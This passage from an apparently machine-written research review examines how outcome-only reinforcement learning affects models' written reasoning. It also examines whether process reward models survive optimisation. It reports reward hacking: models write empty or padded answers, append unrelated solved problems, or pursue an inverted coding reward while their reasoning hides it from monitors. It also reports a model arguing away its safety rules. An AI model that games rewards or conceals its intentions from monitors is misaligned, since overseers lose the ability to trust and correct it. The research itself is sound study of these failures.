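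Korbak and colleagues argue that unrewarded reasoning should be informative. But outcome-only training gives a model no incentive either to hide a bad intention or to write it down. A preference for Gemini, for example, can become a habit that the model follows without describing it.

Yan and Hewitt also copied the reasoning from the length task into the untrained versions of the models. They had set the length limit so that nine in ten of a model's ordinary responses would meet it. With the copied reasoning, the untrained models exceeded the limit 85% to 93% of the time, because the reasoning listed so many topics to cover. The reasoning clearly had high causal importance but low monitorability, since the monitor usually failed to predict its effect on the output. Xiong and colleagues' analysis suggests that the reverse can also happen.

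The title refers to degradation, but the models hardly ever hacked before training, so there were few earlier hacks to use as a baseline for monitoring. It is more accurate to say that monitorability was low from the moment the hacks appeared. The coding reward is also unusual because it gives nothing to a fully correct program, while ordinary weak tests would reward correct and incorrect programs alike. And a monitor that could see the outputs would catch a broken word limit by counting the words.

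Removing the limit from the prompt left the average score about the same, at 0.19 instead of 0.21, so low monitorability doesn't require an open contradiction between the prompt and the reward.

Telling the model about the reward did help. Yan and Hewitt gave another language model samples of outputs with their scores and asked it to work out what the reward favored. For coding, this second model described the reward as "effectively inverted relative to the stated intent". They then repeated the training from the start, with this description in the prompt for half of the attempts, and updated the model being trained as though the description were absent. That model learned to state the real objective in its reasoning even without the description. The monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%, and the average score in the table rose from 0.13 to 0.37.

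The remedy needs a second training run, and in the judging task it caused more false alarms about models trained on the true reward. Most of the models still exploited the reward about as often as before. A developer who reads such a description might do better to fix the reward before training again.

### What accounts for the disagreement

Whether outcome-only training degrades reasoning depends largely on whether the task requires written reasoning. Competition maths usually does, at least for the models in these experiments, and there Wen and colleagues found sounder solutions and Yu and colleagues found reasoning that mattered more to the answer. But a model can solve small grid puzzles, tell simple lies or show a bias towards Gemini without written reasoning. The outcome reward then doesn't depend on the text, so the text can get worse without lowering the reward. The comparison with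 direct-answer training is a practical way to tell the two kinds of task apart, although its result holds only for a particular model at a particular stage.

Yu and colleagues used accurate checkers, and reasoning still became empty on many tasks, so this kind of decay doesn't require a faulty reward. When the reward is accurate, an empty chain of thought hides a correct method at worst. A misspecified reward makes empty reasoning a bigger problem, because the model has learned to do something its users don't want, and its chain of thought may contain no evidence of this for a monitor to find.

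Two monitorability scores can also measure quite different abilities. In the hint tests, the cause of the model's behavior is in the prompt, and a monitor can often succeed by noticing that the reasoning mentions it. In Yan and Hewitt's tests, the cause is in past rewards, not in the prompt. This difference may reconcile their result with that of Xiong and colleagues. If training makes a model pay more attention to its prompt, its reasoning will mention hints more often and score better on hint tests. But if that model has learned to cheat, its reasoning would also describe the task it was given while it does another. No one has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the finding that instruction-following data, which rewards attention to the prompt, raised the scores the most.

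For the largest models, outsiders depend on what developers publish. Guan and colleagues tested models such as o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, and their results may not hold for later models. They warn that monitorability could decline even if developers put no training pressure on the reasoning, for instance because larger models rely less on writing it down.

The last difference is the starting model, which may be the easiest for a developer to control. Xiong and colleagues began with models that already wrote long chains of thought, and monitorability usually rose at first. Yu and colleagues began with models that had not been trained to do this, and on many tasks the little reasoning they had dwindled. In these runs, outcome rewards seem to have strengthened useful reasoning where the model already had some, but seldom created it where it was missing.

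## Does earlier training on steps last through outcome-only training?

Outcome rewards seem to work best on a model that already reasons well, so a developer might first teach a model good steps, then train it only on results. R1's training followed roughly this order, starting with its cold-start data. This works only if the model keeps using those steps once the reward no longer depends on them. Uesato and colleagues tried it and found that trace error barely changed. Two experiments from 2026 seem to contradict each other.

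### A chess model that states its evaluations

*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used chess because a program can check individual claims about a position as well as the final move. The model reads a position in standard text notation, writes an analysis and names the best move. Each position has 27 legal moves on average, and only one counts as correct.

The researchers first generated 10,000 written analyses from the evaluations of Stockfish, a strong open-source chess engine, and fine-tuned the model on them. Each analysis covers the engine's top three moves. For each move, it describes any capture, check or forced mate, gives a likely continuation, scores the position in pawns and estimates the player's chance of winning (the win rate). It then recommends the move with the highest win rate. The format is fixed, so a program can find every claim by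 matching simple patterns.

The next stage was 300 steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO on chess puzzles. In the outcome-only version, the reward, apart from a format check, was a small neural network's estimate of the chance of winning after the chosen move. The network is a learned model, unlike the checkers in most RLVR, but its estimate doesn't depend on the analysis.

The other version, verifiable process supervision (VPS), started from the same fine-tuned model and added a reward for the claims:

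$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{move}} + \lambda\sum_{k=1}^{7} w_k r_k.$$

Each $r_k$ is a score between 0 and 1 for one kind of claim, the weights $w_k$ add up to 1, and $\lambda$ was 1. Six scores compare the model's claims with the rules of chess or with Stockfish's evaluations. The seventh checks whether the model chose the move it had given the highest win rate.

Numerical claims can earn partial credit. A stated win rate within 0.1 percentage points of Stockfish's earns full credit, and the credit falls linearly to zero at a difference of 10 points. If Stockfish gives a win rate of 82% and the model gives 87%, the claim earns about 0.51. This is a soundness reward because the model earns it for stating its chances accurately, not for improving them. GRPO still credits every token in an answer equally, so the method doesn't assign credit to particular steps.

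### Giving more weight to the hardest claims

Some claims are much easier than others. Whether a move gives check follows from the rules, while a good continuation requires looking several moves ahead. Kim and colleagues therefore adjusted the weights during training. They kept a running average $\mu_k$ of each score and set

$$w_k = \frac{e^{(1-\mu_k)/T}}{\sum_j e^{(1-\mu_j)/T}},$$

where $T$ controls how strongly the weights favor difficult claims. They also set a minimum weight so that training never ignored a claim completely. With three kinds of claim, average scores of 0.95, 0.50 and 0.05, and $T=1$, the weights would be about 0.20, 0.31 and 0.49. In the actual run, the weight on checks fell from 0.143 to 0.05 within 20 steps, while the weight on continuations rose to 0.24.

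Adapting the weights mattered more for models that had first learned from a million positions instead of 10,000. Their average win-rate error was 18.7 points with adaptive weights and 22.0 with fixed ones. Their continuations also got worse early in reinforcement learning with both, and recovered only with adaptive weights. A taught skill can decline even when the reward includes it, if the model has easier ways to increase its reward.

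### What happened to the taught analysis

The researchers ran the comparison on three Qwen models and on a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. The table gives results on held-out puzzles. "Consistent" is the share of positions in which the model chose the move with its own highest win rate:

| Model | Training | Best move found (%) | Win-rate error (points) | Consistent (%) |
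|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning only | 21.2 | 31.0 | 96.1 |
| | Then outcome-only | 53.4 | 45.2 | 72.1 |
| | Then VPS | 53.6 | 21.8 | 97.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Fine-tuning only | 21.5 | 34.6 | 97.8 |
| | Then outcome-only | 54.1 | 73.2 | 31.2 |
| | Then VPS | 54.5 | 28.6 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Fine-tuning only | 16.4 | 36.3 | 96.4 |
| | Then outcome-only | 54.6 | 100 | 0 |
| | Then VPS | 54.4 | 23.8 | 96.8 |
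| Qwen3-1.7B | Fine-tuning only | 12.8 | 44.6 | 92.9 |
| | Then outcome-only | 51.4 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| | Then VPS | 52.2 | 25.0 | 97.9 |

Outcome-only training more than doubled the number of correct moves but damaged the analysis in every model. Keeping the step checks prevented the damage while barely reducing accuracy. Since nearly every fine-tuned model followed its own win rates, the fall in consistency is the clearest sign that the models lost something they had learned.

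The win-rate error is harder to interpret, because a missing claim counts as an error of 100 points. The 4-billion-parameter model's average error of 100 almost certainly means that it had stopped stating win rates, which also left nothing to compare for consistency. It still predicted continuations, and these matched the engine's slightly more often than before, at 32.1% of moves instead of 29.7%.

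The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model may have done something similar on a smaller scale. Leaving out about a fifth of its claims would explain the whole rise in error from 31.0 to 45.2 if the remaining claims were as accurate as before. Kim and colleagues also give conflicting figures for this model, reporting an error above 90 points by step 200 in their text, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

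The printed analyses contain false statements as well as omissions. One example is a "forced mate in 10" with a win rate above 99.99% in a position where no such mate exists. The Qwen model's descriptions of captures were correct 39.9% of the time before outcome-only training and 21.5% afterwards. VPS raised that figure to 61.5%, but its analysis was still often wrong, with an average win-rate error of almost 22 points.

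### Why training for better moves could break consistency

The fine-tuned Qwen model chose the move it had given the highest win rate in 96.1% of positions, and it found the best move in 21.2%. Its highest-rated move can therefore have been the best one in at most about 25% of positions. A model that kept following these ratings would have earned less reward than one that found better moves some other way. Under outcome-only training, the model could either improve its ratings or stop relying on them.

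VPS shows that the ratings could be improved. That model found the best move 53.6% of the time and was consistent 97.8% of the time, so its highest-rated move was right in at least 51% of positions. But an outcome reward doesn't require this improvement. Wen and colleagues' theorem implies that such a reward favors following the ratings only if they lead to better moves. The fine-tuned model had learned the form of a sound analysis but lacked the knowledge to make it useful.

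This explanation is an inference from the averages, but an experiment supports part of it. The researchers changed the order of the win rates in a finished analysis and asked the model for its move again. The VPS model changed its move in 93.6% of positions, and the outcome-only model in 41.5%. The researchers didn't run this test on the fine-tuned model, so the results can't show how much the move's dependence on the win rates changed during training.

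### The same comparison on school maths

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment on GSM8K, using a 0.6-billion-parameter model and its base version. VPS rewarded correct calculations and a final answer that matched the conclusion of the reasoning. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Training | Right answers | Correct calculations | Answer matches reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Fine-tuning only | 44.6 | 63.8 | 82.1 |
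| | Then outcome-only | 76.0 | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| | Then VPS | 76.3 | 90.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | Fine-tuning only | 52.8 | 66.9 | 85.1 |
| | Then outcome-only | 72.1 | 61.8 | 73.1 |
| | Then VPS | 72.2 | 97.4 | 95.8 |

The match between answer and reasoning declined in both models. In the first model, 76.0% of answers were right but only 62.1% matched the reasoning, so at least 13.9% of its solutions had a right answer that the reasoning did not support. According to the paper's abstract, outcome-only training degrades calculations, but they improved by two points in the first model and got worse only in the base version. Correct intermediate figures help produce a correct answer in maths, so outcome rewards favour them to some extent.

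Rewarding correct calculations alongside the answer also kept the match with the reasoning at 81.7%, close to where it had started, even though the step reward covered only the calculations. A developer may not need a separate check for every property worth keeping, though the checks still wouldn't catch Nina's ribbon error.

### Starting without the taught format

The researchers also trained models on outcomes without first teaching them the format. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 50.7% on the chess puzzles, close to the 53.4% it reached when taught the format first. The 1.7-billion-parameter model never learned to give a valid answer without that teaching, although it reached 51.4% after fine-tuning. Earlier training can therefore help a model start learning from outcome rewards, even if the taught reasoning later disappears.

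The reasoning had no fixed format, so a program couldn't check its claims. Instead, three language models rated it from 1 to 5. The outcome-only 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 2.58, and a VPS checkpoint with equal accuracy averaged 3.42. Part of that gap may reflect the rating instructions, which favored analyses with several candidate moves and specific win rates, both of which VPS taught.

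The length limit also affected what a model learned. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, a 4-billion-parameter model often went through legal moves one by one without analyzing them. With a limit of 1,024, it reached similar accuracy in about 200 tokens. Under the higher limit, answers of 256 to 512 tokens were right 86% of the time, compared with 27% for those over 1,024 tokens. Kim and colleagues think the long answers reflect confusion, but harder positions could also cause both longer answers and more mistakes.

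### A few examples with a lasting effect

In the other experiment, good reasoning became more common after the model had stopped training on explanations. Yu and colleagues took eight of their puzzle tasks on which outcome-only training had left the reasoning nearly empty, including rotating grids of numbers and solving small sudokus. They asked o3-mini, a stronger model, to explain solutions as a teacher would to a student. They fine-tuned their 3-billion-parameter model on 2, 8, 64 or 512 of these explanations, leaving out the final answers, and then trained it on outcome rewards alone.

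Approximate values at the end of training, read from their graphs and averaged over the tasks, were:

| Explanations used first | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Both measures rose during the outcome-only phase if the model had first been fine-tuned, and fell otherwise. Accuracy also improved, from a plateau of about 0.3 without explanations to roughly 0.5–0.63 with the larger sets of explanations. On the grid puzzles, the model began writing out each intermediate grid instead of restating the instructions. A 1.5-billion-parameter model showed similar gains in both measures from 8 or 64 explanations, and mostly kept or extended those gains during reinforcement learning.

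Eight explanations are too few to teach a model much about sudoku, but they can show it how to use its written reasoning on the problem. That gave outcome rewards a useful behavior to reinforce.

### Whether the results conflict

The two experiments measured different properties, since causal importance and sufficiency don't test whether the steps are true. A chess analysis that invents a forced mate and then recommends the mating move could score well on both measures, but a check against Stockfish would reject it. The same model could therefore improve on one set of measures and get worse on the other.

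But different measures probably don't explain the whole disagreement. The chess model's moves stopped matching its stated win rates, which is close to that part of the reasoning losing its causal importance. The number of teaching examples doesn't explain the disagreement either, since the chess model had 10,000 and kept less of what it learned than the puzzle model, which had 64.

A better explanation is how useful the taught steps were to the model. When a 3-billion-parameter model rotates a grid in stages, it can carry out each stage, and the result is the input to the next. Writing the stages helps it get the answer, so outcome rewards reinforce them. In chess, the model had to write engine-quality evaluations that it couldn't produce accurately, and it could choose a move without them. Uesato and colleagues' result also fits, because a large model can do school arithmetic and needs the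 intermediate figures.

Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Yu and colleagues could check whether the intermediate grids are correct, and Kim's group could measure causal importance before and after the outcome-only phase. Until then, the safest reading is that taught steps can last when they help the model get the outcome reward and may be lost otherwise.

### Forgetting less does not mean reasoning better

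Research on forgetting might suggest that taught steps will last. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO using a right-or-wrong reward and no penalty for drift. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on maths, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. As the GRPO models improved at the new task, their scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuned models that performed equally well on the new task had forgotten considerably more.

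The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's responses to the new task had moved from the original model's. This distance was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same responses. A curve based on it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in the language models. Reinforcement learning changed the model's responses less because it trained on the model's own attempts. Fine-tuning on examples chosen to keep the distance as small as possible caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

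Their theorem also bears on sound reasoning, although they didn't apply it that way. Suppose a model gives response $y$ to a question with probability $p(y)$, and the reward $R(y)$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Among all policies that always answer correctly, the closest to the original is

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)\,R(y)}{\sum_{y'}p(y')\,R(y')}.$$

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning ends at the closest such policy the model can represent. If the model can represent $q$ itself, training makes every right response more likely by the same factor, whether or not its reasoning is sound.

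In the earlier example of 100 attempts, 36 had sound reasoning and a right answer, and 18 had flawed reasoning and a right answer. Under $q$, two thirds of the responses would have sound reasoning, up from 40% of the original attempts. But trace error would still be one third, because the proportion of flawed solutions among the right answers wouldn't change. For a single question, this idealised outcome training preserves sound steps and flawed steps that happen to lead to a right answer equally well.

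Real models depart from the theorem because all questions share the same weights, so a calculation that helps on many problems can spread to others, as can a shortcut. Clipping, limited training time and rewards with more than two values also cause departures. The theorem is therefore useful as a neutral baseline, and the results of Wen's group and Kim's group depart from it in opposite directions.

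The forgetting experiments measured skills other than reasoning on the task being trained. A chess model could keep its general knowledge while its chess analysis deteriorates. The researchers leave open whether the relationship holds for the largest models. R1-Zero's training also lasted far longer than any run in the chess experiment.

### Taught behavior under later training

Developers also teach models values and rules of conduct before further reinforcement learning. Like training on reasoning steps, this training may not last if later rewards don't depend on what it taught. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites work by Schoen and colleagues (2025) in which the effects of training against scheming, or covertly pursuing unwanted goals, weakened only slightly under later capability training. It also cites experiments in which the effects of other alignment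 training did not last.

Their own experiments used rewards that directly opposed what a 20-billion-parameter model had learned. They taught it a constitution with rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations, along with arbitrary preferences for certain cheeses and for America. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. After 60 steps, it gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests in a test set, compared with 82% for a model without the constitution. By 120 steps, the two rates were about equal. Continuing to reward the model for following the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the change, but the rate still reached 65%.

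The model's reasoning kept traces of the lost rule. In 92% of its harmful answers, it first argued that its rules didn't apply, for example because a makeshift knife was "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the model without the constitution. Similarly, in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a model that had learned a charter from documents sometimes quoted it word for word while reasoning, but then made the choice that later training had rewarded instead. A developer who looked only for the taught language could wrongly conclude that the lesson had survived.

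Taught behavior can fade even when the later reward doesn't oppose it. In the constitution experiments, the preference for America often weakened under such rewards, while the cheese preference mostly survived. The model had followed both almost perfectly beforehand, so a good score at the end of teaching doesn't guarantee that a behavior will last. What the model had learned lasted better in behavior that the later reward didn't directly target. After training on coding tasks that rewarded cheating, it still cheated about half as often on a set of written tasks as the model without the constitution.

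Other evidence is less direct. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that harmless later training on a model's own reasoning restored some of its scientific ability but eroded behavior it had learned. Teaching the model from documents before fine-tuning made that behavior more durable. This was a single run, and the later phase may not have used reinforcement learning. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) found that a two-point lead in programming from earlier training survived 20 steps of GRPO. The paper describes this as only a preliminary check.

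A developer can avoid depending on the effects of earlier training to last by keeping some of its signal in the later training. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replacing 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mixture with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. With the same amount of computation, the resulting model beat the standard one on 44 of 53 separate evaluations. When the 5% contained only health conversations, the score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%.

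That experiment shows that a small reward can influence behavior well outside its own domain, even when most of the training has other goals. It doesn't show how long the effect would last after the reward stopped. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that their model also held up better against harmful prompts and harmful fine-tuning, but they didn't test whether the effect persisted through a later phase of ordinary reinforcement learning.

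## Do step rewards hold up when a model is optimised against them?

The chess experiment kept its step rewards accurate by having a program check each claim. Most reasoning can't be checked that way, so step rewards usually come from a learned scorer, and a model may learn to raise its score without reasoning better. DeepSeek gave this risk as one reason for dropping process reward models, and Choudhury's household agent raised its score this way when trained for too long against one reward model. Later experiments show how this happens and which precautions help.

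### Why a good judge can be a bad reward

Lightman and colleagues used their PRM to pick among solutions from a fixed model. In reinforcement learning, each update moves the model towards whatever the PRM scores highly, including text unlike anything in the PRM's training data.

Suppose a PRM wrongly gives full marks to a kind of empty answer that the model writes once in 100,000 attempts. If the PRM picks the best of 1,000 solutions, an empty answer appears on about 1% of problems, so the mistake lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point. In training with 500 attempts per round, one would appear about every 200 rounds. It gets a large positive advantage, and the update makes similar answers more likely. Later rounds contain more of them, until the model writes little else.

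In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K. Every model they trained on the PRM's scores alone eventually learned to exploit it, even though the PRM did well on two tests. When it was used to choose among 1,024 candidate solutions to each MATH problem, its choice was correct 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote. It also scored slightly above the previous best on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution.

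### Two scorers that failed in different ways

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024. Its only reward was a PRM's score, while the researchers tracked its accuracy separately. They did this with two published PRMs:

| | Skywork PRM | Qwen PRM |
|---|---|---|
| What it estimates | The chance of a right answer | Whether each step is correct |
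| Score used as the reward | The last step's | The lowest of any step |
| Reward during training | Rises from 0.1 to above 0.8 | Reaches 1.0 within 100 steps |
| Accuracy | Never above 3–4% | Falls to 0% |
| What the model learned to write | Elaborate but flawed solutions | One empty sentence |

The paper's abstract describes rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but the reward of 0.9 fits only the Qwen run.

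In that run, the model ended up answering every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The PRM gave this sentence full marks because it contains no mistake. A soundness reward only penalises errors, so a model can earn it without attempting the problem. On Nina's problem, for example, a PRM might score the three lines of a correct solution 0.95, 0.97 and 0.96, and an opening remark about working out her change 0.99. Each response's reward is its lowest step score, so the remark alone would earn 0.99 and the full solution 0.95.

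Tiwari and colleagues' tests on finished solutions fit this explanation. The Qwen PRM's score dropped by 0.78 on average when they inserted an unfounded assumption, and by 0.85 when they changed the numbers in the question but not in the solution. It dropped by only 0.07 when they removed the question. This PRM is good at detecting steps that contradict the question, but barely detects that the question is missing.

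For the Skywork run, the researchers tested how much of the higher reward came from style. They took the trained model's solutions to AIME 2025 problems and had another model reword them without changing the mathematics. The average scores were:

- 0.246 before training
- 0.641 after training
- 0.472 after training, once reworded

Rewording the trained model's solutions removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain in PRM score, or 43%. In a separate test, rewording ordinary solutions lowered a larger Skywork PRM's score by only 0.02 on average, so the trained model had probably learned phrasing that this kind of PRM scores highly. The other 57% of the gain remained after rewording, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning, because the model still solved almost none of its training problems.

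The experiment was a hard test for any PRM because such a small model can solve hardly any AIME problems. Nearly all the solutions that the PRMs scored were therefore wrong, leaving little correct reasoning to reinforce. The results show that a PRM's scores can rise sharply while accuracy stays near zero. They don't contradict Cheng and colleagues' finding that training on PRM scores can help a model that already solves some of the problems.

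### Why adding up step scores invites padding

Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with the sum of all the rewards from that step onwards. Cheng and colleagues consider this sum the main reason that models exploit PRMs. Suppose a PRM scores each line of a solution to Nina's problem from −1 to 1:

| Solution | Line scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, three lines | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
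| Nina's, with the ribbon error | 0.9, −0.8, 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Five easy lines, then Nina's | 0.9 five times, then as above | 5.3 | −0.8 |
| Five easy lines and no solution | 0.9 five times | 4.5 | 0.9 |

If a solution's score is the sum of its step rewards, adding five easy lines such as "Nina starts with 10 euros" makes a flawed solution score twice as high as the correct one. The extra lines don't raise the score if it is the minimum step reward instead.

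The credit for individual lines changes too. In the padded solution, the sum gives the first easy line a credit of 5.3. The ribbon line gets −0.1, because the good line after it almost cancels its bad score, so the model learns mainly to write more easy lines.

Cheng and colleagues' alternative is to let the worst step decide. If $w$ is the step with the lowest score, the credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

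Every line up to and including the ribbon line now gets −0.8, and the line after it gets 0. The lines before the error are also penalised because they led to it.

To avoid rewriting the training code, the researchers replaced each score with

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

and added these up as usual. The lower a step's score, the more weight it gets. At the setting they used, $T = 0.1$, almost all the weight in Nina's solution falls on −0.8, so the total is very close to the minimum.

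They also compared the two methods on a real attempt from training, which had three lines of planning followed by six lines of solution that contained several errors. The sum made the planning more likely and the flawed solution lines less likely. The minimum made every line less likely, with the largest reduction at the first wrong line.

The minimum also has a weakness. In the last row of the table, five easy lines without a solution have a minimum of 0.9, higher than the correct solution's 0.8.

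### What the minimum fixed

The researchers trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems. They compared PRM scores alone, answer checks alone, and a mixture in which every problem had PRM scores but only a tenth had an answer key. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, even in the mixture. By step 80, the model's average on five maths tests had fallen to about 30%, well below the 39.5% it had started with. With minimum scores, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The averages for the best saved version of each model, in percent, were:

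| Model | Before training | PRM only | Answers only | PRM and a tenth of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The paper gives 49.3 for the PRM-only version of the second model, but that version's five scores average 48.3. PRM scores therefore worked about as well as answer checks, and the models needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy. The mixture did best in every row, but in the second row nearly all of its lead comes from one 40-problem competition, where it solved 33 problems and the other two versions solved 24 each.

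Reporting the best saved version also leaves out how training ended. When trained on the PRM alone, the model began to exploit it at around step 270, and its PRM reward rose while its accuracy fell sharply. This eventually happened in all the PRM-only experiments.

Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of exploitation:

- **Planning without solving.** On a trigonometry problem, one model wrote seven headed steps about which identities to use and never calculated anything. Summed scores caused this.
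- **A whole solution in one step.** In one version of the method, the researchers subtracted an average score for every step a solution contained, so longer solutions lost more. Their code treated each blank line as the end of a step, and the model learned to stop leaving blank lines. They fixed this by subtracting an average that didn't depend on the number of steps.
- **No solution at all.** The model wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. A PRM of this type reads from left to right and scores each step without knowing whether anything follows, so it can't tell an empty answer from a polite opening.

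They consider the last kind inevitable when such a PRM is the only source of reward, however the scores are combined. In their main runs, checking answers on a tenth of the problems was enough to prevent it. A model that writes empty answers on most problems will also write them on the checked ones, where the answer check gives them no reward.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports the same patterns with other PRMs. A model trained against a PRM that had learned from labeled data ended up writing empty or nonsensical answers. With a PRM trained without labels, the model trained considerably longer before it began stopping after a single step. The researchers attribute the type of exploitation mainly to patterns in how the training data was labeled, which suggests that a developer could predict some of these failures by studying the labels.

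### A collapse that the answer check let through

Combining PRM scores with answer checks didn't prevent collapse in every run. When the researchers doubled the weight on the PRM scores, training went well until step 361. Then the model started producing long, highly repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The checker gave these full marks, and the PRM's training data had contained no such repetition. Five updates later, accuracy and reward had collapsed.

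The researchers then used a program to detect repeated text and counted repetitive solutions as wrong. This hardly helped, because the model learned to repeat itself in slightly different words. A developer who uses answer checks to stop a model from exploiting a PRM still needs the PRM, or something else, to detect when the quality of the text declines.

### When the judge explains itself

Cheng and colleagues hoped that generative PRMs, which write out their judgements, would be harder to exploit. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tested such PRMs in *ScalePRM*. Their best one, with 14 billion parameters, explains whether each step is correct and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. They used it to train a 7-billion-parameter maths model with GRPO, without an answer key.

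The simplest reward was the verdict, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Within 50 to 100 training steps, the model was earning the maximum reward while its accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero. It had learned to attempt the problem, then append an unrelated one that it could solve. In one example, the model had to work out how many minutes a walk takes. It answered 2.5 instead of 204, then correctly multiplied a small matrix by a number, and received full marks.

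The remedy was a strict format check. A solution earned a reward only if it had a single marked answer and nothing after it.

The researchers then tried to use the step judgements directly, which produced two opposite failures. One reward combined the verdict $y$ with the share of correct steps, $k$ out of $n$:

$$0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y.$$

If 2 of a solution's 19 steps are wrong, the share of correct steps is 0.895. Splitting the correct steps until the solution has 39 steps raises the share to 0.949 without fixing either mistake. The model learned to split its steps. It solved one problem about number bases in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later. The longer solution also lists 14 among the divisors greater than 16, a mistake the shorter one doesn't make, though it discards that case two lines later.

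The other reward divided each step's score by the number of steps. A correct step in a ten-step solution was worth 0.1, but a correct solution written as a single step was worth 1, so the model put everything into one step.

Rahman and colleagues also tried a method they call selective advantage, which assigns credit to a step only when the PRM's judgement of it agrees with the result for the whole solution. Steps judged correct in successful solutions become more likely, steps judged wrong in failed solutions become less likely, and all other steps get zero credit. But the number of steps grew without limit, because the PRM performed poorly on long solutions and marked few of their steps as wrong. They name "step penalties" as the remedy for these problems but don't define the term.

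With the format check in place, the model trained on the verdict averaged 47.4% over six maths tests, compared with 43.9% for one trained on real answers and 34.5% before reinforcement learning. Random rewards produced no improvement, so the gain is unlikely to have come from training on just any signal. The PRM was twice the size of the model it trained and had learned from a 32-billion-parameter model's judgements, so it could supply knowledge that an answer key doesn't contain.

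The 47.4% came from giving every token in a solution the same credit, based on a single verdict, so it isn't strictly a result for step rewards. On a narrower set of three tests, selective advantage scored 44.0% and the plain verdict 41.1%, while the reward based on the share of correct steps did worst. Checking the steps before giving a verdict seems to have helped more reliably than rewarding each step.

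### Letting the answer check go first

All these methods use the step scorer on every problem. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses it only on problems where every attempt fails, from which plain GRPO learns nothing. The paper's 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every sampled attempt on 45.6% of the MATH training problems at first, and on 39.9% after one pass through the data.

For each problem, the method works as follows:

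1. The model writes eight solutions, and a program checks the answers.
2. If some are right and some are wrong, training uses ordinary GRPO and ignores the PRM.
3. If all are right, the reward produces no update.
4. If all are wrong, a PRM scores every step.

In the last case, step $j$ of solution $i$ gets the sum of its own score and all later ones, $c_{i,j}=\sum_{k\ge j} r_{i,k}$. Its advantage is

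$$A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j}-\bar c}{\sigma(c)},$$

where $\bar c$ and $\sigma(c)$ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps of all solutions to that problem.

Take just two failed solutions. The PRM scores the steps of one 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and those of the other 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1:

| | Sum from this step onwards | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| First solution | 1.9, 1.0, 0.2 | +1.77, +0.38, −0.85 |
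| Second solution | 1.1, 0.2, 0.1 | +0.54, −0.85, −1.00 |

The model learns to start more like the first solution and to avoid the steps where each one went wrong.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages don't change if a stylistic habit raises all the sums for a problem by the same amount or multiplies them by the same factor. This rules out one way of exploiting the PRM, but not padding. If every step score rises by 0.1, the sum for the first of eight steps rises by 0.8 and the sum for the last by 0.1. A failed solution with extra easy steps also has larger sums early on. Cheng and colleagues warn against these sums, but the method uses them for problems where no answer is right.

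The gate appears to keep this under control. These are averages over six maths tests, in percent, calculated from the paper's individual scores:

| Training | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, answers only | 24.8 | 42.0 |
| Dr. GRPO, answers only | 26.6 | Not reported |
| PRM score for the whole solution | 10.0 | 40.9 |
| The same, only when all answers are wrong | 26.7 | Not reported |
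| VeriGate's step credit on every problem | 21.7 | Not reported |
| VeriGate | 27.8 | 43.6 |

The PRM is the same Qwen model that gave full marks to an empty sentence in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment. When it supplied the entire reward for the smaller model, the average was far below plain GRPO's. Adding the gate raised the average from 10.0 to 26.7, and crediting individual steps added only about one more point, so most of the benefit came from deciding when to use the PRM.

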